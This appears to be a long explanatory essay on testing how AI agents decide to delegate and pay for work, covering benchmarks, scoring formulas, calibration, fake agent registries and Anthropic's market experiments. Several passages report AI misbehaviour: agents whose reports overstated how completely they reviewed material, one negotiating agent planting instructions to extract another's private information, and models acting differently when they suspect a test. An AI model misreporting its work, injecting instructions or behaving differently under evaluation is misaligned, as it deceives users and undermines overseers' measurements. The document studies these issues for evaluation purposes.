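An agent that never buys anything can't overpay, but it also fails at tasks it could have paid someone to solve. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents spend, using 304 tasks in which each action has a price in made-up units. Searching local documents costs 18, reading one costs 22, a web search costs 70, calling a research agent costs 260, and asking a person costs 520.

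In one task, the agent has to find out which comics brand a song on a 1977 album refers to. The local documents don't contain the answer, and the budget of 480 is enough to call the research agent. In another task, the agent has to find out who introduced a 14th-century notation system. A local document names the person, and the budget is only 90.

Two simple programs show why a test needs both kinds of task. One always searches locally, spending 82 units on each task, and it fails the first and passes the second. The other always calls the research agent. It passes the first task for 322 units, but spends 364 on the second and breaks the budget. This second program passes 76.3% of tasks across the whole benchmark, but only 12.2% in the groups where the agent should save money. Wu and colleagues therefore report the lower of two scores, one for those groups and one for the groups in which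 some or all tasks need a more expensive option. The programs could read the correct answers, so their scores are a check on the benchmark's design and aren't comparable with the models' scores.

The three language models that had to choose from the price list did badly. On the lower-of-two measure, Claude Sonnet scored 7.3%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 6.1% and GPT-5.4 3.6%. All three are older than the models in the Agent Money Benchmark, so current models may do better.

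Wu and colleagues then changed the budgets. On 115 tasks that required the research agent, GPT-5.4 never called it with a budget of 202 units, which was too small to pay for it. It called the agent once with 370 units, which was enough, and three times with 644. GPT-5.4 spent little mainly because it gave up or answered early. On 72 tasks that a cheap search could solve, Gemini's use of the research agent rose from 1.4% to 19.4% as its budget grew, simply because it had more to spend.

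The paired tasks differ in their questions and evidence as well as their budgets, so they can't isolate the effect of price. A delegation test can do that by offering the same job at two prices. Suppose the assistant would translate some easier letters correctly 45% of the time by itself, and a correct translation is worth 200 credits. Working alone is then worth 90 credits on average. Hiring Kurrent Desk, which succeeds 90% of the time, is worth 100 credits on average if the fee is 80 credits, and 85 if the fee is 95. The assistant should hire it at the lower price and do the work itself at the higher one. If it makes the same choice at both prices, it isn't weighing the cost of help against the benefit.

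## How is a decision to delegate scored?

A tester can score delegation by running one delegator on the same tasks under three conditions: alone, with free use of the market, and with the tester imposing the best stand-in for each task. Suppose its success rates are 0.40, 0.55 and 0.90. The delegation gain is

0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15.

The delegator could have gained at most 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, so its 15-point gain was 30% of what was possible. The 0.90 is the *delegation ceiling*, an estimate of the success rate if every task went to the agent best suited to it. A 15-point gain is hard to judge without a ceiling, because it would be nearly perfect in a market that could add only 16 points.

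The three rates don't show what the delegator did wrong. It would score 0.55 if it gave a random 30% of the tasks to the best agent and did the rest itself, since

0.3 × 0.90 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.55.

It would also score 0.55 if it handed every task to an agent that succeeds 55% of the time. The overcautious delegator needs to hire more often, while the undiscriminating one needs to choose better agents, so a tester has to score each decision separately as well.

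### What counts as working alone?

The gain depends heavily on what the delegator can do in the solo condition. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, had four models look up facts such as the publication years of books and the growth rates of countries. Some facts were older than the models' training data and some were newer. When a model delegated, its helper was a fresh copy of the same model with access to web search. These are the average shares of correct answers:

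| Condition | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, without web search | 53% | 1% |
| Alone, with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Free to delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Made to delegate | 77% | 66% |

On the newer facts, a model that was free to delegate scored 63 points higher than one that couldn't search, but 11 points lower than one that could. A tester who takes away the delegator's usual tools in the solo condition will therefore credit the market with help that the delegator didn't need. The delegator should also keep those tools when the market opens. In this experiment, it lost its own web search whenever it had helpers.

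Imposed delegation did worse than working alone here, so it did not provide an upper bound. GPT-5 got 89% of the 2025 growth rates right by itself and 35% when it had to delegate. Bad instructions were one cause of such losses. When asked for the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its helper to find the year of a song with the same title. The helper correctly gave the song's year, 2015, which did not answer the user's question.

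A tester can measure this kind of loss by testing the best stand-in on both the user's original requests and the delegator's versions of them. If the stand-in succeeds on 90% of the originals and 75% of the rewritten requests, the delegator's rewriting lowered the success rate by 15 percentage points. The four models in the experiment are from 2025, so newer ones may rewrite requests better.

### How many tasks does a test need?

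A gain of 15 points can easily be luck in a small test. The usual formula for the number of tasks needed in each condition is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a market with no effect would produce a false alarm in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that the test would detect a real gain of this size four times in five. For rates of 0.40 and 0.55, this gives

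*n* = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.2475) / 0.0225 ≈ 170.

Detecting a gain half as large would take about 680 tasks per condition. The tester can use fewer by giving the delegator the same tasks in both conditions and comparing the results task by task. For example, if the market turned 20% of the tasks from failures into successes and 5% from successes into failures, about 85 tasks would be enough.

Results from a small test can be noisy. *MarketBench* ran the same marketplace of six models twice on the same 50 programming tasks, and the marketplace solved 29 the first time and 23 the second. That six-task difference is larger than the market's published lead over a single model, which was five tasks.

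### What is a success worth?

A success rate says nothing about cost, so a tester can compare expected utilities, as in the earlier choice between Kurrent Desk and its rival. Take a task worth $2 to the user. An agent that charges $0.40 and succeeds 90% of the time is worth

$2 × 0.9 − $0.40 = $1.40,

and one that charges $0.05 and succeeds half the time is worth

$2 × 0.5 − $0.05 = $0.95.

The expensive agent succeeds 40 percentage points more often and costs 35 cents more, so it is the better choice for any task worth more than 87.5 cents. A tester therefore has to tell the delegator what the task is worth, or there is no right answer to score against. This break-even calculation doesn't depend on how a particular job turned out, unlike the Agent Money Benchmark's figure for waste per dollar.

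### Did the delegator need help?

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Eval*, scored the decision to delegate with two error rates. They read the descriptions of 166 office and research tasks and judged whether an agent should use subagents for each one. The *under-delegation rate* is the share of the 89 tasks judged to need subagents on which the agent used none. The *over-delegation rate* is the share of the other 77 on which it used them anyway. A tester needs both rates because an agent that always delegates has an under-delegation rate of zero.

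GPT-5.6 Sol came close to doing that. It delegated on 82 of the 89 tasks marked for delegation, but also on 72 of the 77 that it supposedly could have handled efficiently alone. Its success rate was lower with subagents than without, and it cost $4.20 more per task. Kimi K3 used no subagents on half of the tasks marked for them, yet it was the only one of eight models whose success rate, speed and cost all improved compared with working alone.

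The best performer's decisions thus went against the answer key about half the time, which casts doubt on the key. Ding and colleagues marked a task for delegation if the work could be split into parallel parts or if delegating would spare the main agent a lot of reading. This rule is a reasonable guess, but nobody had measured whether delegating those tasks helped. In a simulated marketplace, the tester can instead use the skill table and the delegator's solo results, and mark a task for delegation only if hiring is worth more than working alone.

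To make that comparison itself, the delegator needs to know its own chance of success. Here is how the models' forecasts in *MarketBench* compared with their results:

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% |
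| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% |

The researchers graded the forecasts with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Only the two Claude models scored better than they would have by always forecasting the average success rate. The models were worse at predicting token use. Gemini 3 Pro predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens per task and used about 56,000.

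In a simulated auction built from these estimates, underconfidence was expensive. A model that failed a task paid a $2 penalty, so one that put its chance at 63.2% needed at least

$2 × 0.368 / 0.632 = $1.16

to break even, before its running costs. No buyer in the auction would pay more than $1. GPT-5.2 won 5.4% of its auctions and earned less than a cent per task, when perfect self-knowledge would have earned it 38.5 cents. Gemini 3 Pro won 84.6% and earned the most, because it was good enough at the work for overconfidence to do little harm. On harder tasks, the same overconfidence could have been ruinous.

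The researchers then showed each model a summary of its past results. The average estimated chance of success rose from 72.7% to 80.6%, much closer to the actual success rate of 79.0%, but average profit stayed at about 8 cents. A model that estimates 80% for every task can be right on average, but its estimates don't show which tasks it will fail, and a delegator needs that information to decide which tasks to hand over. A tester should therefore check whether the delegator's estimates are lower on the tasks it goes on to fail. All six models have since had successors, which may be better at predicting their own failures.

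### Did it choose the right agent?

The fullest attempt to score the choice of agent is *DecisionBench*, from May 2026. Each of 11 models from seven companies took a turn as the delegator, with the other ten available for hire. The tasks came from three existing test suites: 133 research questions from GAIA, 132 customer-service conversations from τ-bench, and 160 exercises in using software tools from BFCL. Every delegator did all 425 tasks under five conditions, which makes

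11 × 425 × 5 = 23,375 runs.

The delegator hired a peer (another model) by calling a tool named call_model with the peer's name, a description of the subtask and a budget. The peer saw only the description. The five conditions differed in what the delegator could learn about its peers. In four of them, it could request a peer's profile with a second tool, and in three of those four, the prompt also contained a summary of every peer.

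A delegation counted as correct if it went to the peer with the best record on earlier tasks in the relevant skill. The table shows how often delegations were correct, alongside the average score on GAIA, the benchmark on which the delegators hired most often.

| Information about peers | Sent to the best peer | Delegations scored | GAIA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names only | 14.2% | 339 | 40.7% |
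| Profiles from public sources, in the prompt | 7.5% | 227 | 39.5% |
| Past success rates, in the prompt | 20.8% | 250 | 40.3% |
| Summaries by two language models, in the prompt | 15.5% | 233 | 39.3% |
| Past success rates, on request only | 29.5% | 122 | 40.8% |

Across all three suites, the quality of the finished work in every condition was within about one point of "names only", which is within the range of chance. But the share of delegations that went to the best peer varied about fourfold. The researchers conclude that testing only the finished work would miss real differences in how models delegate. They also recommend letting a delegator look up its peers with a tool instead of putting descriptions in its prompt.

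The general point about measurement is sound, but the evidence for the recommendation is weaker than the table suggests. With ten peers, picking at random would find the best one about 10% of the time, so most of these figures are not far above guessing. Only a comparison of the two conditions with past success rates isolates the effect of putting the summary in the prompt. Models chose correctly 52 times out of 250 in one and 36 out of 122 in the other. A gap that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if every choice were independent, and probably more often here because a few models made most of the choices. The gap between "names only" and "on request" is too large to attribute to that kind of chance. But the "on request" prompt also advised models to delegate when a peer had a clearly better record, so that advice may explain part of the gap.

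The researchers also ran each combination of model, suite and condition only once, so the results don't show how much a delegator's choices vary between runs. The shares cover only some of the delegations, since the table accounts for 1,171 and the published rates per task imply about 3,300. The scoring program infers the relevant skill from the steps before the delegation, so it probably couldn't score delegations made at the start of a task. Of the 832 scored delegations in the four conditions with profiles, 688 had the same default label, for correct use of tools. The score therefore mostly shows how often delegators picked the one or two peers with the best record in that skill, and gives little evidence of whether they matched different peers to different jobs.

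There is a simple reason why better choices might not have improved the finished work: the models rarely delegated. On τ-bench they did so 89 times in 7,260 tasks, and in the "on request" condition they averaged about 0.08 delegations per task over the three suites. Suppose that picking the best peer raises the chance of finishing a task by 20 points. Increasing the share of correct choices from 14.2% to 29.5% would then raise overall success by

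0.08 × 0.153 × 0.20 ≈ 0.0025,

or a quarter of a point. The experiment's margin of error was several times larger. A tester who wants to know whether better choices lead to better results needs tasks that the delegator can't do alone, so that it has to hire someone.

Some delegators also favoured models from their own company. GPT-5.5 sent 19 of its 52 delegations (36.5%) to the only other OpenAI model in the pool, 3.65 times the rate expected from random choice. Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash favoured their own companies' models by a factor of about 1.5, on much larger samples. The Claude models showed no preference, and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked Google's other model less often than chance. These comparisons with chance don't show whether a preference is a mistake, since the other model from the same company may be good at the job. A tester can check by comparing *routing regret*, the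 success rate lost by not hiring the best agent, between same-company choices and the rest.

### How high is the ceiling?

*DecisionBench* also estimates how well its delegators could have done. For each task in the "names only" condition, it assumes that the delegator gave the whole task to the peer with the best record in the main skill involved, and that the peer succeeded as often as it had before. It then repeats the estimate, assuming that peers would succeed 30% less often because the delegator's description leaves things out.

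| Suite | Actual score | Estimated ceiling | Gap | Gap if peers succeed 30% less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 41% | 68% | 27 points | 15 points |
| τ-bench | 70% | 85% | 15 points | 6 points |
| BFCL | 54% | 85% | 31 points | 19 points |

The ceiling is optimistic by construction, as the researchers acknowledge, because it includes no cost for planning the work or combining the results and treats new tasks as no harder than the old ones. Luck probably inflates it further. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, passed 79% of 52 tool-use tasks. If all ten peers had a true success rate of 79%, the luckiest would typically pass about 87% of that many tasks, and the estimate would use that peer's figure. The ceiling may be too low in one respect, since it allows only one delegation per task and a delegator might do better by splitting a job among several specialists.

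The delegations behind these figures were never run. DecisionBench has no condition that makes the delegator use the best peer and none that removes the option to hire, so it can't measure the delegation gain defined above.

Ding and colleagues tested imposed delegation by giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash a prepared plan that stated when to use subagents and for what. The model followed the plan almost perfectly and finished in about 13% fewer steps, but its success rate was about the same as when it worked alone, and the runs cost more than three times as much. The subagents ran on the same model as the main agent, so they added no new skills. A market of specialists could offer much more, which is a good reason to measure the ceiling with the actual stand-ins.

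### Does more delegation mean better work?

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence that the number of times an agent delegates, though easy to count, is a poor measure of quality. The study tested models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling accounts at month-end, and scored each answer by the share of experts' criteria it met. Eight models did the tasks twice, once in a basic set-up and once in software that also let them start subagents.

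| Model | Subagents per task | Basic set-up | With subagents available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4.9 | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| Grok 4.5 | 2.3 to 3.2 | 40.8% | 48.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 1.1 to 1.4 | 52.6% | 49.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.2 to 0.4 | 32.4% | 33.7% |

Claude Fable 5 used subagents in 89% of its attempts, but its results did not improve. Only Grok 4.5 improved by a statistically significant amount, and that gain may have had another cause, because the software also blocked repeated tool calls and checked each call for errors.

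The subagents in this test could only read files, but most of the 74 failures that the researchers examined from the three best models were reasoning errors made after the model had found the right documents. The subagents were also the model's own helpers, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from hiring a skilled accountant. Before building a market, a tester can check why the delegator fails alone and whether any stand-in is better at that part of the job.

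Comparing tasks on which an agent delegated with tasks on which it didn't can also mislead, because an agent may save delegation for the hardest work. Benchek and colleagues found this pattern with spending. Raising a model's budget improved its scores, but under any fixed budget, it tended to score lower on the tasks where it spent more. This was because it spent more on hard tasks and still did badly on them.

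The tester can avoid this problem by deciding when the agent delegates. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) did so in 1,200 runs with six models. The tasks and files were identical, and a single instruction either required the agent to use subagents or told it to work alone. The agents read more of the material when they had to delegate, but when they still hadn't read everything, their reports continued to mislead readers about how complete the review was. A delegation test should therefore compare what the delegator tells the user with what it and its hired agents did.

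### Care as well as outcome

A delegator might hire the first agent listed in the directory, pay without asking a question and still receive excellent work by luck. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which covers meeting scheduling and the haggling described earlier, uses two scores to separate luck from skill. *Outcome optimality* is the share of the available benefit that the agent secures. *Due diligence* is the share of its decisions that match those of a simple rule-based agent in the same situation. The rule-based agent gathers information before acting, opens with the user's preferred terms and concedes only when better options have run out.

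Both scores run from 0 to 1, and Microsoft splits each at 0.5:

| | Careless process | Careful process |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | Lucky | Robust |
| Poor outcome | Negligent | Ineffective |

In the scheduling tasks, GPT-4.1 was robust 63% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 90%. In the haggling tasks, GPT-4.1 was mostly negligent and the three newer models were mostly ineffective. Negligent and ineffective agents may need different remedies. Telling a negligent agent to gather information might help, but an ineffective agent already does that. Explicit instructions to push for the user's interests raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.21 in scheduling but only 0.12 in haggling.

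For delegation, the rule-based agent might try part of the task itself, read several cards, send the two most promising candidates a sample with a known answer, and hire whichever does better. The tester would count how many of these steps the delegator takes when they are worth their cost.

The weakness of a diligence score is that it rewards similarity to one particular procedure. When models haggle carefully but get terrible prices, Microsoft takes this as a sign that the models lack ability, but the rules might instead describe a poor way to haggle. Running the rule-based agent as the buyer and recording the prices it gets would help settle this. A tester should do the same with any model of a careful delegator before marking other agents down for departing from it.

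### How to score the checking of returned work

When a stand-in returns its work, the delegator can mistakenly accept bad work or reject good work. The tester should report the rate of each mistake, because a delegator that never checks anything can still have high overall accuracy. If 90% of the returned work is good, accepting everything is right 90% of the time.

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) reports both for an automatic verifier that judged 229 completed retail tasks:

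| | Rejected | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 137 wrong results | 83 (61%) | 54 (39%) |
| 92 correct results | 16 (17%) | 76 (83%) |

Before the verifier's check, 40% of the results were correct. Of the 130 results that passed, 58% were correct, so a user would still receive wrong work fairly often.

Whether a check of this quality is useful depends on what the delegator does next. Return to the $2 task and suppose that the delegator hires the $0.05 agent first, checks the result and hires the $0.40 agent only if it rejects the work. If the check is free and never wrong, and the agents' failures are unrelated, this plan is worth

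$0.95 + 0.5 × $1.40 = $1.65,

which is better than the $1.40 from hiring the expensive agent at once. With the verifier's error rates, the delegator would reject the cheap agent's work 39% of the time, and the plan would be worth about $1.33. The delegator would then do better to pay for the good agent from the start. A tester who scores the hiring decision without knowing how well the delegator checks could mark the right choice as wrong.

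In this example, accepting bad work is the more expensive mistake because it gives up a second attempt worth $1.40. Rejecting good work costs $0.60, which is another $0.40 fee plus a 10% chance that the second agent fails and the $2 is lost. *Agent Mesh* (2026) makes the same argument about automatic checks on delegated work: an agent can try again after a mistaken rejection, but a mistaken acceptance leaves the error in place. The paper also records 12 cases in which trying again was pointless because faulty checks kept blocking correct work. In the worst case, the agent used 107 turns without getting anything accepted. A delegation test should therefore record how many times the delegator sends the same job back.

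To measure the two error rates, a tester can have the stand-ins return a mixture of correct and faulty results and compare how the delegator reacts to each. Stojanovska and colleagues compared reactions to naturally occurring answers. Delegators openly challenged about 3% of all answers but at most 0.3% of the correct ones, so a challenge was usually justified. They asked a helper to repeat the job after 8.8% of correct answers to questions about newer facts and 8.6% of all answers, so these requests had little to do with whether the answer was wrong. In a market, the user would pay for each repeat.

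The delegator should get no credit for rejecting faulty work if the user still ends up with it. In Ding and colleagues' comparison, errors passed along from subagents accounted for more than half of the cases in which an agent succeeded alone but failed with subagents. The tester should track each planted error through to the final result and record whether the delegator fixed it, hired someone else, told the user about it or handed it over as finished work. If the assistant with the old German letters can't get a page translated reliably, telling the user so is much more useful than giving them a confident guess, and should earn credit.

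## How closely do simulated markets match real ones?

Most simulated marketplaces are much tidier than the open agent registries that researchers measured in 2026. In those registries, few entries include an address for contacting the agent, most reviewers appear to be fake, and most payments are between linked wallets. A delegator that scores well in a tidy market could easily do worse in a messy one. Its score can also be misleading if real sellers and users behave differently from simulated ones, or if the delegator acts differently when it detects signs of a test.

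### What do real agent registries contain?

ERC-8004 is a standard for agent directories on public blockchains. It opened on Ethereum in January 2026 and on two other networks, BNB Smart Chain and Base, a few days later. Anyone can register an agent for a small transaction fee. The entry should link to a file that works much like an agent card and lists one or more addresses where the agent accepts work. A second registry holds ratings from clients. A third, for independent checks of agents' work, had not yet opened when Xiong and colleagues collected their data in May. This is what they found:

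| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file | 29.3% | 83.3% | 26.9% |
| Valid file that lists an address | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers who appear to be fake | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings once those reviewers are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Overall, only about 7% of the agents had a valid file with an address in it. Even fewer may work, because an agent may not respond at its listed address. A delegator that picked entries at random would need about 33 tries on Ethereum, 25 on BNB Smart Chain and 7 on Base to find an agent it could try to contact.

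Many of these entries are placeholders that their owners created in bulk. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions produced nearly half of all the agents, and the largest created 182. Commercial catalogues can be much better. AgentSearchBench copied agents from three of them, and software could run about four in five of those agents.

A few lines of code can remove empty entries before the delegator sees the list, but bad ratings are harder to filter out. The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but the rule applies to wallet addresses, and one person can open many wallets. The researchers put the median cost of faking or ruining a reputation at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two networks. They flagged reviewers who seemed to be one person or group posing as many independent clients. They inferred this from patterns of behaviour, so some of the flags may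 be wrong.

The flagged reviewers had rated 96.2% of the rated agents on Base but only about a quarter of those on Ethereum, so most rated agents on Ethereum still have some ratings when those reviewers are excluded.

Even honest ratings are hard to use. A rating is a number with up to two free-text labels that say what it measures. If one client enters 99 for uptime and another enters 5 for a five-star job, the average of the two is meaningless. A client can attach proof that it paid the agent, but the standard doesn't require this, and Xiong and colleagues found few ratings that anyone could trace to a real job.

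In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed the same standard across 26 networks in August and counted 386,665 agents and 527,270 ratings. BNB Smart Chain had 62% of the agents but only 2% of the ratings. Base had 10.5% of the agents but 79% of the ratings, and it is the network where Xiong and colleagues had found the highest share of suspicious reviewers three months earlier.

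The two studies also report different sizes for the registry. Jin and colleagues counted 40,591 agents on Base, about 10,000 fewer than the earlier study, even though the registry had been open longer. The earlier study read registrations directly from the blockchain, whereas Jin and colleagues used totals from a public interface that may omit some entries. Whichever count is right, the number of registered agents is a poor estimate of how many a delegator could hire.

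### How much of the payment traffic is real demand?

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether payments are better evidence than registrations, since a payment means someone has spent money. The study counted 136.7 million payments made on Base through x402, the payment protocol described earlier, over the 280 days to June 23, 2026. They were worth $44.1 million in total.

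Investigators of other markets look for fake trading by checking for automated accounts, regular timing and identical amounts. These signs don't help with x402 payments, because a genuine agent that buys data at a fixed price of a tenth of a cent also produces them. Ling and colleagues therefore traced where the money ended up. A fake trader could fund a hundred wallets, have them pay "sellers" that the same trader controls, and then move the takings back to the starting wallet. In a genuine purchase, the seller's takings don't go back to whoever funded the buyer.

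By this test, 21.2% of the payments were fictitious, because the money went back to the same wallet or circulated within a closed group. Another 63.8% went from one wallet to another in the same linked group. These payments aren't necessarily fake, since a company that holds wallets for many customers' agents can produce the same pattern, but they aren't evidence of independent buyers. Only the remaining 15.0% went outside any group the researchers could identify.

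The fictitious payments were larger than average and made up 54% of the money, which leaves at most $20.3 million that might reflect real demand. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service they could name. Real demand lies somewhere between these two figures, which differ by a factor of more than 100.

An owner pays almost nothing to fake demand in this way by sending the same money round in circles. The blockchain fees for all 136.7 million payments came to about $355,583, or roughly a quarter of a cent each, and the facilitators paid them.

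Jin and colleagues are more optimistic about the same protocol. They counted 11.64 million payments on Base over 30 days, with a mean value of 5.5 cents, and conclude that x402 supports an active market with about five sellers for every buyer. But they count any address that received a payment as a seller. Over the longer period that Ling and colleagues studied, 116,781 addresses received payments, and only 624 belonged to services listed on Base in Coinbase's catalogue. The five-to-one ratio could reflect a wide choice of sellers, or fewer owners with many wallets each.

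The catalogue is full of near-duplicates. In June it had 25,163 listings for Base, which led to only 811 payment addresses. Two sellers had produced 77% of the listings from templates and earned about $2,234 between them. Most of the 811 addresses had received at least one payment, which could have been a test purchase, but only 249 had earned $10 or more.

Ling and colleagues also sent one request to each of the 910 servers behind the listings. A working x402 service should reply with a request for payment. Of the servers, 474 did so, 331 replied without requesting payment, and 105 didn't reply. The check was deliberately simple, using one type of request and one address per server, so it may have missed some working services.

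### What would a realistic mock directory need?

Suppose a tester builds a mock directory of 1,000 listings modelled on Coinbase's catalogue. About 775 of them would be near-copies from two sellers, so a search for a translator might return a full page of listings that all lead to the same translator. Unlike the capability twins in SSR-AgentBench, these copies aren't separate agents, so a delegator that contacts five of them for a second opinion gets the same opinion five times. The tester should record how many different owners the delegator considered, as well as how many listings it opened.

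About half of the servers would fail, either by timing out or by replying with a web page or an error instead of a price. If failures are independent, a delegator that gives up after one attempt would reach a working seller about half the time, while one that tries up to three sellers would reach one 87.5% of the time. Testing both delegators in a directory where every stand-in answers would not show this difference.

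The tester would also need to add bought reputation. Kurrent Desk, the good translator from the earlier examples, might have 12 ratings averaging 4.6 out of 5, each with proof of payment. Its worse rival might have 400 perfect ratings, none with proof, from wallets that all opened in the same week. A delegator that sorts by average rating or number of ratings would hire the rival, while one that checks where the ratings came from would probably hire Kurrent Desk. Sellers can also inflate their sales figures by buying from themselves, so a few stand-ins should have thousands of sales that all trace back to their owner.

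It is best to add these faults one at a time. If the tester adds dead servers, duplicates and fake ratings together and the delegator's success rate falls from 80% to 55%, the tester can't tell which fault caused the drop. The good stand-ins should stay the same throughout, so the best available result doesn't change.

A tester who copies today's registries exactly may also be preparing the delegator for the wrong market. Many owners probably register agents and make payments in the hope of a reward, so the registries could become less messy if the rewards end. Some markets are also closed to strangers. For example, Huawei's phone assistant passes work to companies that have agreed to take part, so a clean directory imitates its market fairly well. The tester should decide which market the delegator will use, then copy that market's faults.

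### How do simulated buyers and sellers compare with real ones?

Even a perfect copy of a directory wouldn't show whether the people and agents in the test behave like real ones. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a partly real, partly simulated market, described in its *Project Deal* (2026). Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents traded on the company's chat system for a week without consulting the employees.

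Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and belongings, and honoured the deals from only one. In that copy, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people then brought in the goods and swapped them. All the agents in that copy and one other ran on Claude Opus 4.5. In the remaining two, each person had an even chance of getting the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Participants learned which copy was real only after filling in a survey about all four.

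Because the same item was on sale several times across the copies, they allowed a comparison between agents that a single real market could not have provided. Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was.

Participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku, and rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time. This suggests that in a delegation test, user satisfaction is a poor substitute for measuring what the delegator achieved.

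In the honoured market, one agent bought its owner a snowboard that was the same as the one he already had. The data files in most simulations rule out this kind of failure. In Magentic Marketplace, each customer comes with a complete list of requirements, so the purchase would have got full marks for fitting the customer's tastes and budget. A real person rarely mentions everything that matters. The owner of the German letters, for example, might never think to tell the assistant that a cousin has already translated ten of them.

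Anthropic followed this with a more controlled market, *Project Swap*, in September 2026. Employees at six offices each gave away a book and sent an agent to trade for another. According to *AI ska förhandla din lön*, a Swedish news report by Realtid, 201 employees took part. The agents' rankings of ten books matched the employees' own on 61% of pairs, an average of about 27 out of 45, compared with 22 or 23 from guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat.

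Anthropic re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Such re-runs fall between a real market and a fully simulated one. The books and the owners' tastes are real, and the tester can change one thing at a time, but the owners aren't bound by the results.

The model again made more difference than the instructions. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on the number of sales, the prices it got or the prices it paid. In Project Swap, some agents were told to be ruthless and others to make sure everyone got a book they liked. According to Realtid, the ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Haiku to Opus gained about six times as much.

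Invented markets don't always give the same results as real ones. When Microsoft's researchers told GPT-5.4 to push for its user's interests in simulated haggling, its score rose by 0.12, also on a scale from 0 to 1. This result isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's, because the scores measure different things and Anthropic compared two sets of instructions rather than adding one. Still, testers who find that a better prompt helps in an invented market should check this with real users' preferences before relying on it.

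A tester can also check a simulation by first re-running the real market many times with nothing changed. If the real market produced 40 hires and the re-runs produced between 35 and 46, the simulation is at least consistent with what happened. If the re-runs produced between 60 and 75, something in the simulation is making hires too easy, and its results with other models deserve less trust. Passing this check is weak evidence because it uses only one real market, but failing it is informative.

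A simulator can also replay real behaviour. For Project EVE, Anthropic built a simulator from historical buy and sell orders in EVE Online, a space game whose players run a complex economy. According to the Dutch news report *Claude speelt zelfstandig online game en leert zelfs zijn teamgenoten te verraden*, from Dutchcowboys, Claude Fable 5 averaged a return of 43% over nine simulated two-week periods, compared with about 4% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. Fable 5 mostly bought goods cheaply and resold them at a small margin.

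The orders in this simulator come from real players, but those players can't respond to the agent's trades. If an agent used the same strategy in the live game, rivals would probably notice and undercut it, reducing its returns. The comparison between the two models may be more reliable than the returns, since both traded against the same orders. A delegation test that uses recorded work has a similar weakness, as the router tests described earlier suggest.

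Real opponents also try things that a tester might not think of. Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School has run more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over matters such as jobs and rents. Realtid reports that one agent tried to trick the other side's agent into giving up private information by planting instructions in its messages. Warm agents consistently did better than cold, ruthless ones in that study, whereas ruthless agents had a small advantage in Project Swap. Both results could be right, since the goods, models and scores all differed, but a tester can't assume that a bargaining style that works on one set of simulated opponents will work on other agents.

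Project Deal and Project Swap are limited guides to delegation. The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and Anthropic says it didn't make the first market especially competitive or adversarial. More importantly, the agents traded goods that already existed. A buyer's agent can describe what it wants badly without changing the snowboard being sold, whereas a translator who gets a poor brief may do the wrong job. These markets are therefore good evidence about bargaining and how well agents know their users, but they hardly test whether an agent can explain a job or check the result.

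### Does it matter if the delegator suspects a test?

The delegator may also behave differently in a test. Language models sometimes write in their answers or reasoning that they may be in a test, though considering this possibility doesn't always change how they act.

A tidy mock market probably makes the delegator more likely to suspect a simulation, although this is an inference, not an experimental result. In such a market, every agent card is complete, every agent answers within seconds, exactly one agent fits the job, and prices are round numbers of credits. The payment request may even name a test network, which reveals that the money has no value. A model trained on text about real agent registries could recognize these features as unusual.

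A delegator's suspicion that the market is simulated could make its score too high or too low. If it thinks someone is grading its care, it might read more cards and check more of the returned work than it normally would, which would raise its score. A delegator that thinks the money is pretend might hire the most expensive agent every time or skip the trial page, and its score would be too low. Both effects could occur in the same trial and partly cancel out.

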